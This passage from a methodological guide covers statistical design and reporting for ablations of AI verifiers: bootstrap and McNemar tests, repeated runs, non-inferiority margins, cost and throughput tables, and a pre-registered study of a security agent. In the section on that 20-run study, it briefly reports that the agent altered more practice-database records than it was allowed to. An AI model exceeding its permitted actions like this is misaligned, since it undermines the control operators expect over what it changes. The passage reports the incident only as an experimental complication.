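For the team's data, the interval around the 21.3-point gain is about 16 to 27 points. Resampling the arms separately would break the pairing and widen it to about 13 to 29. The bootstrap also gives an interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.5 for the break-even value from earlier (14/48, or 0.29), at which the verifier becomes worth using. The verifier is clearly worthwhile if a wrong patch does more than half as much harm as a correct one does good. If the ratio is close to 0.3, 200 reports are too few to tell whether the verifier is worth using.

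The bootstrap fails when an important outcome never occurs in the sample. If all 138 released patches had been correct, every resample would also show 100% precision, and the interval would have no width. A simple rule is that when n outputs contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 138 patches, that is about 2.2%, so precision could be as low as 97.8%.

### Repeated runs of the same case

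Results can change between runs of the same system. Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice on 25,282 questions at temperature zero, and 1.3% of the outcomes changed. The total score moved by only 0.02 points because the changes nearly cancelled out.

Agents vary more, since one different word can lead them to open a different file or use a different tool. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each of 12 configurations. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run fixed the bug, and the other put the new code in the wrong place.

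A team can measure this variation by running the removal arm twice and comparing the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If such tests show significant differences more often than chance would explain, the setup may have a fault, such as files left over from an earlier run.

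Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error. Prediction noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises because the test contains one set of questions and not another. More runs reduce only the prediction noise. For a difference between two arms with n cases and T runs of each case,

variance = B/n + W/(nT),

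where B measures how much the verifier's true effect varies between cases and W measures how much the difference varies between runs of the same case.

When the total number of runs (n cases times T runs per case) is fixed, adding new cases lowers the standard error at least as much as repeating existing ones. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for the score of a single system. If case difficulty accounts for five times as much variance as the agent's inconsistency between runs, 100 cases with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten cases with 40 runs each.

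A new bug report requires an engineer or a new set of tests to grade it, while rerunning an old one may require only computing time. Repeats can be very effective in a paired comparison, because both arms face the same difficulty and much of the data noise cancels out. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect a difference of about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding enough repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

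Suppose the software team reruns its system with one retry and all reports are equally hard. With one run per report in each arm, the 12.5-point gain in correct yield would have a margin of error of 8.3 points. Five runs per report would reduce the margin to 3.7 points. But a real verifier helps more with some bugs than with others. If its true effect varied between reports with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin for bugs in general could not fall below about 2.8 points, however many times the team ran each report.

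### Treating repeats as new cases

Five runs of 200 reports make 1,000 pairs of results, but not 1,000 independent cases. Suppose half the variance in the paired differences comes from differences between reports that persist across runs. The variance of the average is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as a formula for 1,000 independent pairs gives, so the calculated standard error would be 42% too small. This is a common mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

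To avoid treating repeated runs as independent cases, the team averages each report's runs within each arm and subtracts one arm's average from the other's, which leaves 200 differences. McNemar's test no longer applies because these differences can be fractions. Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test for such scores. It repeatedly swaps the two arms' results at random within each case and counts how often the swapped data show a difference at least as large as the real one. For a bootstrap, the team resamples whole reports, keeping each report's runs together.

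Reports can be related too. If the 200 reports came from 20 programs, several might involve the same badly written file, and a verifier that analyzed that file correctly would do well on all of them. The team should then resample whole programs. With only three or four programs, no resampling method can show how well the result would carry over to other programs.

### How many cases and runs

The number of cases depends on the size of the effect and on how often the arms disagree. A study of two screening tools for malnutrition, *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, uses the standard formula for McNemar's test. If d is the expected difference and q is the expected share of discordant pairs, then

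n = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²))² / d².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a significance threshold of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d (the power).

Take the team's system with one retry, and let both arms share the first draft. The full arm should gain a correct patch on about 30 of the 200 reports and lose one on about five. This gives q = 35/200 = 0.175 and d = 25/200 = 0.125, so

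n = (1.96 × 0.418 + 0.84 × 0.399)² / 0.0156 = 85.4,

which means 86 reports. If each arm writes its own drafts, the expected difference is the same, but q rises to 0.37 and the team needs 184 reports. Sharing the first draft therefore cuts the number by more than half. If the gain were only half as large and q stayed at 0.175, the team would need about 350 reports. The exact test requires slightly more than the formula gives.

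The weak point is q, which the team has to guess or measure in a pilot study. Leaving out cases on which the arms are bound to agree can raise q. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times, with some randomness, on 12,032 questions and found that the outcome never changed on 5,604 of them. They suggest dropping such questions when testing whether a compressed model has become worse. This is risky when testing a verifier, because a bug that the generator always fixes alone still shows whether the verifier wrongly rejects good patches, and a bug that it never fixes alone may show whether criticism helps.

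Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between systems with 80% power on a fixed benchmark takes about nine runs per system, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. These figures treat the 500 bugs as fixed, so they can't be used to infer how the systems would do on other bugs.

A team that tests its system on one task needs even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each. The typical variation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs favoured the weaker pairing 28% to 44% of the time, and reliably detecting the differences between agents would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each. Three runs were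 still useful for finding a good program, because choosing the best of three outputs, after rejecting any that broke the rules, reliably gave a better one than a single run.

### Showing that a loss is small

Some ablations test whether the verifier does harm. Suppose the team tests a system with retries on 50 bug reports. On four reports, only the removal arm releases a patch, and on one, only the full arm does. McNemar's test finds no significant loss of coverage (p = 0.375), but the interval for the change in coverage runs from −15.6 to +4.1 percentage points. The test was too small to rule out that the verifier prevents a release on one report in seven.

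Medical researchers face this problem when they hope to replace a treatment with a cheaper or gentler one. They use a non-inferiority test, which requires them to say in advance how much worse the new treatment may be. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The researchers allowed a difference of up to eight percentage points. They found a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the trial met its criterion.

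The software team can do the same for coverage. Suppose its engineers can handle at most ten extra unresolved reports per 200, so the tolerated loss is five percentage points. The team tests 400 reports, and the full arm loses a release on 14 and gains one on 6. The interval for the change runs from −4.3 to +0.3 points. Since the lower end is above −5, the team can conclude that the loss is within its limit. If the limit were three points, the same data would be inconclusive.

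A difference can be statistically significant and still be within the tolerated range. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models. None exceeded 4.8 points, which was within the study's preset margin of ten.

For a pure filter, the same test uses the interval for correct patches lost, which here ran from 4.2% to 11.4% of reports. The filter would pass if the team had agreed to tolerate a 12-point loss of correct patches, but not a 10-point loss. Moutesidis's full security agent system kept 93.8% of the true findings, but the interval's lower bound of 87.5% fell below the 90% floor set in advance.

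The direction of the test depends on the decision. A team that wants to drop its verifier to save money must show that the removal arm is not unacceptably worse. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses the term "efficiency gain" only when a method is non-inferior and the interval for its saving in some resource excludes zero. A small ablation that finds no significant difference doesn't meet this standard, though readers could easily mistake it for grounds to remove the verifier.

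*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a planning formula in which the number of cases needed is proportional to the share of discordant pairs and inversely proportional to the square of the margin. If the arms differ in coverage on 5% of reports and there is no true loss, a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin and 80% power needs about 160 reports. A one-point margin needs 25 times as many. If the true loss is two points, the test with a five-point margin needs about 430 reports because it must distinguish a two-point loss from a five-point loss.

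Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none of them was based on a numerical margin set in advance. When the margin is chosen afterwards, one can always be found that fits the data. *PRISM* (2026) reports one such result and labels it exploratory. A reviewer had suggested its seven-point margin after the researchers saw the outcomes. A team that set no margin can still report the smallest one its data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the 400 bug reports, that would be a loss of 4.3 points, and readers could decide whether that is acceptable.

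## Reporting quality gains against losses in coverage and throughput

A fair report shows a verifier's gains and losses side by side, including its effects on time and money.

### A reporting table

Suppose that a generator call costs $0.10 and takes 60 seconds, and that a verifier call costs $0.03 and takes 20 seconds. One worker, meaning a process that makes one model call at a time, handles all 200 bug reports. If the reports are equally hard, the software team can expect these results:

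| | Removal arm | Full arm, one attempt | Full arm, up to two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches released | 140 | 126 | 165.1 |
| Wrong patches released | 60 | 12 | 15.7 |
| Precision | 70.0% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Coverage | 100% | 69.0% | 90.4% |
| Correct yield | 70.0% | 63.0% | 82.5% |
| Total cost | $20.00 | $26.00 | $34.06 |
| Cost per correct patch | $0.143 | $0.206 | $0.206 |
| Average time per report | 60 s | 80 s | 105 s |
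| Patches released per hour | 60 | 31 | 31 |
| Correct patches per hour | 42 | 28 | 28 |

The cost per correct patch is the total cost divided by the number of correct patches released, so it includes the money spent on wrong and withheld patches. With one attempt, $8.06 of the full arm's $26 goes to withheld patches.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes a similar measure for comparing language models. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, a correct solution takes 1/R attempts and costs C/R on average. This assumes that someone can recognise a correct solution. Nobody does that in the removal arm, so its cost of $0.143 per correct patch does not include separating the correct patches from the three in ten that are wrong.

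If engineers have to find the wrong patches themselves, the table should also include the cost of their time. If reading a patch takes two minutes and costs $2, and the engineers catch every mistake, a correct patch costs $3.00 in the removal arm and $2.40 in either version of the full arm. The verifier lowers the cost of a correct patch whenever reading a patch costs more than about 19 cents.

### Why a second attempt leaves hourly output unchanged

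Allowing a second attempt raises coverage but doesn't change the cost per correct patch or the number of correct patches per hour. Let m be the average number of attempts per report, k the cost of an attempt and a the probability that an attempt ends with a correct release. Then

cost per correct patch = km / (am) = k/a = $0.13 / 0.63 = $0.206.

The number of attempts and the time both cancel out. The second attempts produce 39 more correct patches but increase the time for the whole batch from 4.4 to 5.8 hours.

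The result depends on the reports being equally hard. In the earlier set of 100 easy and 100 hard reports, first attempts produce 22 correct patches per hour at $0.26 each. Second attempts, which go mostly to hard reports, produce 14 per hour at $0.42 each. A team with a long backlog would therefore get correct patches faster by moving on to new reports, while a team with idle machines and few reports should probably retry. Listing each attempt separately in the table lets readers see this difference.

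Reports should also state how they averaged the cost when problems vary in difficulty. *Cost-of-Pass* defines its measure for one problem at a time. Without a verifier, a correct patch costs $0.11 for an easy report and $0.50 for a hard one, which averages $0.31. Dividing the total cost by the total number of correct patches gives $0.18. Averaging the per-problem costs also gives an infinite result if the generator can never solve one of the problems.

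### Latency and throughput

Latency is how long one case takes from start to finish, and throughput is how many cases the whole system finishes in a given time. Every second of checking worsens both when there is a single worker, but with several workers, a verifier can add latency while reducing throughput much less.

Suppose the team gives the verifier its own worker, so that the generator can start the next patch while the verifier checks the last one. The generator again completes 60 drafts per hour, and the system releases 38 correct patches per hour instead of 28. Each report still takes at least 80 seconds. The verifier's worker is idle two thirds of the time, so it could serve three generators, each with its own worker. The four workers together would release 113 correct patches per hour, which is again 28 per worker.

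In practice, a verifier with no idle time would cause long queues. If drafts arrive at random moments and every check takes 20 seconds, queueing theory gives an average wait of

20u / (2(1 − u)) seconds,

where u is the share of time the verifier is busy. The wait is 10 seconds at 50%, 90 seconds at 90% and 190 seconds at 95%. An ablation that runs one case at a time misses this delay completely.

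Retries also add to the load. If 50 bug reports arrive each hour, one generator that can write 60 drafts an hour can keep up. With up to two attempts per report, it would have to write 65.5 drafts an hour, and the backlog would grow for as long as the reports kept coming. In *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2025) proved that a broad class of "work-conserving" schedulers, roughly those that don't leave capacity idle while work is waiting, achieves maximum throughput for several kinds of agent workload. Better scheduling can't help a generator that has more work than it can do, however. The researchers also note that workflows with loops, such as retries, complicate the analysis.

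A verifier that makes many calls can run some of them in parallel. *BALAR* (2026), which describes an agent that asks users clarifying questions, points out that the delay for a batch of parallel calls depends on the slowest call and not on their sum. The cost is still the sum. Rosset and colleagues list the calls their verifier makes to check a web agent's work. For a typical run with 47 screenshots, it makes 65:

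- three to write the scoring criteria and score the agent's log of actions
- 47 to rate the relevance of each screenshot, all in parallel
- ten to examine the most relevant screenshots, also in parallel
- five to resolve conditions, rescore the run and reach a verdict

If every call took equally long and the other eight ran in sequence, the verifier would take as long as ten consecutive calls but cost as much as 65. The number of calls alone is therefore a poor guide to latency.

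*AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) estimates that its system would have 596% more latency, at the same cost, if it scored items one at a time instead of five at a time. That seems too high, since scoring five items at once can make the system at most five times as fast. The figure was calculated from observed calls rather than measured by running both versions, and a table should label such figures as estimates.

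Another way to hide the delay is to check early. *SAVE-WAM* (2026) describes a robot controller that plans a long series of actions and divides it into short segments. While the robot carries out one segment, the verifier uses a new camera image to check the next. The check adds no delay if it finishes before the robot needs the result. The software team could start a second draft while the verifier is checking the first. This would save 20 seconds on the 31% of reports that need a retry, but waste 20 seconds of generation on the other 69%. It also wouldn't work if the second draft had to respond to the verifier's criticism.

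A verifier can reduce the cost of running a system but make it slower. *VeriTrace* (2026) reports an ablation of an inspector that examines signal traces to help a system debug chip designs. The inspector reduced the number of tokens used for debugging but increased the number of model calls, which made the system slower. The researchers used the number of calls as a proxy for running time because a hosted model's response time varies between requests. This is sensible when calls run in sequence, but a team should also record the actual times.

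The added cost of 30% per attempt in the running example is modest. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that applying a single verifier to one output increased latency by up to 28.9 times and cost by up to 53.2 times, depending on the verifier and the task. In the code-review experiment described earlier, a pair of models cost almost twice as much per solved problem as the better model alone.

A results table needs a separate row for people's time. In a study of *FactReview*, a system that checks claims in scientific papers, reviewers working alone found 5.6 known issues per paper in 95.6 minutes. With the system's report, they found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes. The researchers generated the reports beforehand, so these times cover only the reviewers' work. The system may run for up to an hour per paper, so an author could wait nearly as long as before.

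### Trade-offs in published ablations

Heimdallr is an AI system that looks for security holes in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing*, Hu, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran Heimdallr with and without its verifier on 30 projects from public auditing contests. They compared its findings with the contests' final reports and checked by hand any that were missing from those reports.

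With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model, removing the verifier raised the share of known vulnerabilities detected from 78.9% to 92.5% and the share of findings that were false alarms from 47.4% to 76.8%. These percentages have different denominators, so the next table converts the published rates for all six models into counts per 100 known vulnerabilities.

| Model | Real findings, without → with verifier | False alarms, without → with verifier | False alarms removed per real finding lost |
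|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 → 62 | 527 → 60 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92 → 79 | 306 → 71 | 17 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 38 → 33 | 92 → 15 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 → 40 | 130 → 23 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69 → 57 | 152 → 27 | 10 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 45 → 35 | 78 → 20 | 6 |

The trade-off runs in the same direction for every model, but the ratio of gains to losses varies by more than a factor of three. The verifier also merges duplicate findings, so part of the reduction may not come from its judgement. An ablation that removed the verifier but kept the merging step would measure how much the rest of the verifier contributes.

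Readers need to check that paired figures come from the same arm and the same model. In their abstract, Hu and colleagues report a detection rate of 92.45% and a cost of $2.31 per 10,000 lines of code, but the detection rate is for the version without the verifier and the cost is for the version with it. They give no cost or running time for the version without the verifier, so readers can't calculate how much the verifier adds to either. Their summary of the ablation also combines false-alarm figures from Claude Haiku with overall scores from Claude Sonnet.

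*FactReview* shows the same trade-off for one check within a larger verifier. The check tests whether each experimental conclusion in a paper has a suitable experiment behind it and whether the comparisons are fair. Removing it raised the share of sound claims that the system labels as supported ("coverage" in the paper) from 77.6% to 80.2%. It also raised the share of flawed or questionable claims given the same label ("false support") from 6.8% to 12.7%. These shares are the true and false acceptance rates, t and f, used for the software team. Without the check, the system accepted about 100 more of the 4,033 sound claims in the test and about 180 more of the 3,050 flawed or questionable ones.

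Removing the check was also a poor way to accept more sound claims. *FactReview* has an adjustable gate that sets how many of its checks must find enough evidence before it accepts a claim. With all checks in place and the gate at its most lenient, coverage was 84.7% and false support was 10.4%, both better than with the check removed. A verifier ablation should therefore test at least one other threshold from the risk-coverage curve, in case a looser setting works better than removing the verifier.

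Some checks improve both coverage and the false support rate. On the 28 papers with available code, running that code raised coverage from 76.8% to 80.0% and lowered false support from 8.0% to 6.5%, probably because a successful run provides new evidence that lets the system accept sound claims it would otherwise have left unverified. But running code was expensive. Model calls cost $3.20 per paper on average, while papers with at least one completed experiment cost $14.40 in total, including $10.30 for running code.

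A verifier can also raise the success rate and leave coverage exactly where it was. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, trained models to suppress their knowledge of a famous algorithm and then set them a programming problem that called for it. They did this for 20 algorithms, with 128 trials for each. A test suite decided whether a program passed, and after a failure a verifier explained what might be wrong. The ablation removed these explanations but kept the tests. For the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the results were:

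| Verifier | Successful trials | Algorithms recovered at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 50% |
| The same model | 30.1% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model | 36.6% | 50% |

Because ten of the 20 algorithms had no successes, the success rate on the other ten was twice the overall rate, and it rose from 41% to 73% with the verifier. Without a verifier, the model wrote less after each failure and often gave up. The verifier's explanations kept it working, so it succeeded more often on problems it could already solve, but they did not help it solve new ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more trials would increase coverage more than longer revision would, since the model's first idea largely determines whether a trial succeeds.

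This kind of coverage is a coarse measure. An algorithm that the model recovers in one trial out of 128 counts as much as one it recovers in all 128, and the smallest possible change in coverage is five percentage points. If the model recovers an algorithm in one trial out of 200 on average, there is about an even chance that it won't recover it in any of the 128 trials. The success rate counts trials but ignores their length. Trials with a verifier tend to run for more rounds, so the gain per token is probably smaller than the gain per trial.

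The same word thus describes three different quantities:

| Where | What "coverage" measures | Equivalent for the software team |
|---|---|---|
| Software team | Cases for which the system releases an output | Coverage |
| *FactReview* | Sound claims that the system accepts | True acceptance rate, t |
| Zhao and colleagues | Algorithms solved at least once in 128 trials | Bugs that the system fixes at least once in many independent runs |

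Heimdallr's detection rate resembles correct yield, but its cases are known vulnerabilities, and the system can report any number of findings that match none of them. Coverage gains from these studies can't be compared until they are converted to the same measure.

### What F1 hides

Many papers combine the two sides of the trade into one number called F1. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

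F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Recall is the share of correct items that get through, which for a filter is the true acceptance rate, t. Very different filters can have the same F1:

| Filter | Correct released | Wrong released | F1 | Net value, c = 0.2 | Net value, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 139 | 28 | 0.91 | 133.4 | 55 |
| The team's verifier | 126 | 12 | 0.91 | 123.6 | 90 |
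| Strict | 118 | 2 | 0.91 | 117.6 | 112 |

The last two columns count each correct patch as 1 and subtract c for each wrong one. If a wrong patch does a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good (c = 0.2), the lenient filter is best. If it does three times as much (c = 3), the strict filter is worth twice as much as the lenient one, a difference that F1 doesn't show.

*Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) criticizes F1 for treating all misclassifications as equal, and proposes a measure that makes the relative weight of the two kinds of error explicit. F1 does penalize wrong outputs, but the size of the penalty depends on the score, not on a deliberate choice. A small change leaves F1 the same when each additional wrong output is offset by F1/(2 − F1) additional correct ones. The penalty is therefore about 0.83 at an F1 of 0.91, but only 0.23 at 0.37, the score of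 Heimdallr without its verifier. It shouldn't vary in this way, because the harm done by a wrong output doesn't depend on how well the system scores.

### Turning the table into a decision

Once the penalty c for each wrong patch is stated, readers can use the reporting table to choose an arm. For 200 reports, the removal arm is worth 140 − 60c, the full arm with one attempt 126 − 12c, and the full arm with two attempts 165.1 − 15.7c. At c = 2, the values are 20, 102 and 134. The full arm with two attempts beats the removal arm at any penalty because it releases more correct patches and fewer wrong ones.

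That comparison assumes the team has time to process every report. If reports arrive faster than one worker can handle them, the team should compare the arms' output per hour instead. The removal arm releases 42 correct and 18 wrong patches per hour, while the full arm releases 28.4 correct and 2.7 wrong ones, with or without a second attempt. The verifier is then worth using only if the penalty c is above 0.89. The break-even penalty for a single attempt was 0.29 when the team could process every report, so a shortage of workers about triples it.

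The team can include running costs in the same sum once it sets a dollar value on a correct patch. If a correct patch is worth $10, the extra six cents for checking hardly matter. If it is worth 20 cents, the full arm loses money even when wrong patches do no harm, because each correct patch costs $0.206. *Sherlock* similarly scores verifiers by subtracting a weighted cost from the gain in accuracy. For a system that can withhold outputs, the score also needs a separate term for wrong outputs.

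Hu and colleagues justify Heimdallr's verifier by its effect on F1, which rose from 0.37 to 0.63 with Claude Sonnet. The tradeoff is easier to judge with a dollar cost assigned to each false alarm. If dismissing one takes $100 of an auditor's time, then per 100 known vulnerabilities the verifier saves about $23,500 but loses 13.5 real findings, or roughly $1,700 saved for each finding lost. That is worthwhile for minor flaws, but not for a flaw that could let a thief empty a contract holding millions. Hu and colleagues report that 92% of the real findings the verifier discarded were of medium or low severity, 8% were high and none were critical. A project with a lot of money at stake might still prefer to pay auditors to read the unfiltered list.

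## A pre-registered verifier ablation from design to result

Moutesidis's security agent examines a web application and reports the weaknesses it finds. Each candidate finding is a draft in the sense used so far. A verifier model judges whether the evidence supports the finding, and ordinary code enforces its verdict. The system suppresses a finding by marking it as false before the final report and ships the rest. Every run used isolated practice applications that their developers had made vulnerable on purpose.

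### What went wrong in the pilot

Moutesidis began with a pilot of 15 runs that compared several versions of the agent. He calls the pilot exploratory and does not base his conclusions on it, because faults in the experiment could produce or hide differences between arms.

One fault was in the prompt for an arm that was supposed to test a different check. The prompt contained demand characteristics, which are cues that tell a participant what the experimenter expects, so Moutesidis discarded the comparison. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how much such cues can matter. Models had to compare the lengths of lines after several scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described a routine task, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the famous conformity experiment. Two Llama models stayed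 at or near zero with both prompts, so an experimenter can't assume that a cue is harmless because one model ignored it.

Another fault was in the switch meant to turn off the agent's memory. It stopped the memory from recording anything new, but two other routes still read the history of earlier runs directly from storage. An arm labelled "memory off" therefore received everything the agent had learned before. Such a fault makes a component look useless, because both arms have the component. Planting a distinctive fact in the memory and searching the next run for it would have revealed the problem, whereas checking the setting would not.

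The grading also failed. Moutesidis sent each finding to a model without naming the arm, but the packet included only a written summary of the evidence. Some findings had their proof in a different field, and the grader marked them false. The field depended on which stage of the system had handled the finding, so the error affected some arms more than others. For a while, the full arm, which had all the rules in place, looked the worst. For example, suppose each arm ships 16 findings, of which eight are true in the full arm and six in the removal arm. If the packets leave out the proof for three of the full arm's true findings, its measured precision falls from 50% to 31%, below the removal arm's 38%. Hiding the arm from the grader doesn't prevent this error. Moutesidis found it by comparing the grades with the agent's own log, and he rebuilt the packets from every place where the system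 stores evidence.

The agent's own coverage score was unreliable. It counted runs of listed tools against a fixed list of addresses, and did not count the work that had produced all the confirmed findings. One run that used no active tool had scored nearly full coverage. Moutesidis left the score out of the later studies.

### Fixing the design in advance

Moutesidis pre-registered the next study, committing to the hypotheses, methods, outcomes and statistical tests before the first run. The study had 20 runs on one application, Juice Shop, with ten in each arm. Runs from the two arms were interleaved in random order, and each started with a newly built copy of the application. The prompts differed in one sentence, which told the agent whether the verification stage was on.

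Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, says such a plan should contain the exact prompts, the versions of the models and of any model used as a grader, the rules for excluding runs, and a history of the pilot tests. To show why, she simulated a standard psychology experiment on language models in 2,430 reasonable variants. Depending on the variant, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative, so a researcher who reported only one variant could have supported any of these conclusions. Moutesidis discloses his pilot, but the record of his 20-run study doesn't show the exact version of the grading model, so nobody can be sure of reproducing the grades.

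Some economists think pre-registration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it more necessary, because they let a researcher try many versions and report the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) points out that pre-registration protects against this only if the data don't exist yet, and a researcher can query a released model in private before writing the plan. Low costs make this kind of cheating easier too.

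An outside timestamp at least shows when the plan was written. Moutesidis keeps the frozen plans with the study's materials, which is weaker evidence for an outside reader. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness, because it publishes a hash of its plan but only a private repository records the date. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) had two outside authorities timestamp a hash of its plan. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) put each version of its plan in a public repository before the runs it governed.

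None of these methods rules out secret trial runs. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the experiment and then running it on the next suitable model to be released. They tested this with analyses that had produced false results on existing models. In two tasks, 73.9% and 72.7% of the false results disappeared on the next model. This method is less suited to a verifier ablation, because a new generator can change the verifier's real contribution. If the effect disappeared, the team wouldn't know whether the first result had been false or the new model needed less checking.

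### The 20-run result

The table gives the median of the ten runs in each arm. Recall here is the share of a reference list's weaknesses that a run reported.

| Measure | Full arm | Removal arm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings suppressed | 2 | 0 | 0.00003 (one-sided) |
| Precision of shipped findings | 47.1% | 35.3% | 0.0087 |
| Recall | 21.1% | 15.8% | 0.158 (two-sided) |

The result with the smallest p-value is the least informative. Its p-value of 0.00003 means that only five or six of the 184,756 ways to divide 20 runs into two groups of ten would give a split at least as uneven. But removing the stage that suppresses findings should reduce suppression, so the result mainly confirms that the switch worked, which was worth checking after the pilot. It doesn't show that the verifier suppressed the right findings.

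Precision is better evidence of a benefit, though the arms still overlapped and suppression in the full arm ranged from one to ten findings per run. With ten runs per arm, a rank-test p-value of about 0.0087 corresponds to the full arm having the higher precision in roughly four out of five pairings of runs. Comparing one run with the verifier to one without it could therefore easily have favored the wrong arm.

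The recall figures are based on 19 distinct weaknesses because two of the 20 entries in the reference list mistakenly described the same one. Counting it twice had raised recall from 21.1% and 15.8% to 25% and 20%. The error hardly affects the comparison between arms because every run found that weakness. If only one arm had found it, that arm would have received credit for two. The list is also incomplete, so recall against it doesn't measure the share of all weaknesses that the agent found. Moutesidis set no non-inferiority margin for recall in this study.

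The prompts also changed partway through. In one run of each arm, the agent altered more records in the practice database than it was supposed to, so Moutesidis added the same prohibition to both prompts from the twelfth run on. The median number of suppressed findings in the full arm was 2 before the change and 5 after it, while the removal arm's median stayed at 0. The change can't explain why the arms differed, but the size of the difference may depend on the prompt. Rebuilding the application was supposed to give each run a fresh start, but the agent's working files needed to be reset too. In another run, a file left over from an earlier run nearly caused the agent to write to the wrong record.

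### How much of the precision gap suppression explains

Suppose a run without the verifier produces n findings, 35.3% of them true, and the verifier then removes two false ones. Precision becomes 0.353n/(n − 2). This reaches 47.1% only if n is about eight. Moutesidis's later study averaged 14 candidate findings per run. With 14 findings, removing two false ones raises precision to 41.2%, which explains about half the 11.8-point gap.

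The other half could have several causes. Some runs suppressed far more than two findings, and removing five false ones from 14 would raise precision to 55%. The prospect of a verifier's check may also have led the agent to write better findings. Or the full arm may have started with better candidates by chance. Medians from separate sets of runs can't distinguish these explanations, so the whole 11.8 points should not count as the effect of filtering.

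### Separating the verifier from the rules

The 20-run study switched off both the model that judges findings and the code that acts on its verdicts. That code includes a governor, which limits severity ratings when the evidence is thin and can mark findings as false, and a policy that decides which verdicts take effect. To separate the effects of the model and the code, Moutesidis pre-registered a factorial study with all four on/off combinations. He ran each combination five times on Juice Shop and five times on VAmPI, a second practice application, for 40 runs in total.

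| | Neither | Rules only | Verifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median precision, Juice Shop | 40.0% | 31.2% | 44.4% | 50.0% |
| True findings kept | 96.2% | 100% | 98.9% | 93.8% |
| False findings stopped | 1.7% | 0% | 17.5% | 22.6% |
| Suppressed by verifier's verdicts | 0 | 0 | 11 | 18 |
| Suppressed by governor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppressed by built-in checks | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All 29 suppressions that came from verdicts depended on the model verifier, and the governor marked no finding as false in 40 runs. The built-in checks, which run in every arm, wrongly flagged five genuine findings over the whole study. Verdicts restored three of them, which the arms without a verifier could not do. In earlier drafts of his paper, Moutesidis partly credited the rules for cleaner reports, but he withdrew that credit after seeing these results. He now values the rules for controlling severity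 ratings, handling duplicates and keeping a record of decisions.

One of the two primary tests compared the verifier alone with neither component and found significantly more suppression with the verifier (p = 0.004 after Holm's correction), which shows that the verifier can suppress findings without the rules. The other tested for an interaction, meaning whether the rules change the verifier's effect on precision. The registered measure of the interaction was only +0.04 (p = 0.72). The medians in the table suggest a larger interaction, since the verifier seems to add 4.4 points without the rules and 18.8 points with them, but medians of five runs are unstable.

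This null result doesn't show that the components work independently. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so if all runs vary equally, its standard error is twice that of an average effect, and detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many runs. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, warn that a trial large enough to detect an interaction usually loses the savings in participants from testing two treatments at once. Kahan, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials*, recommend reporting an interaction with its precision. An interval here would show how large an interaction the 40 runs could have missed.

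The condition with rules but no verifier is also hard to interpret, because some of the rules decide what to do with verdicts. Those rules can't have an effect without a verifier, so their value should appear only when the two are combined.

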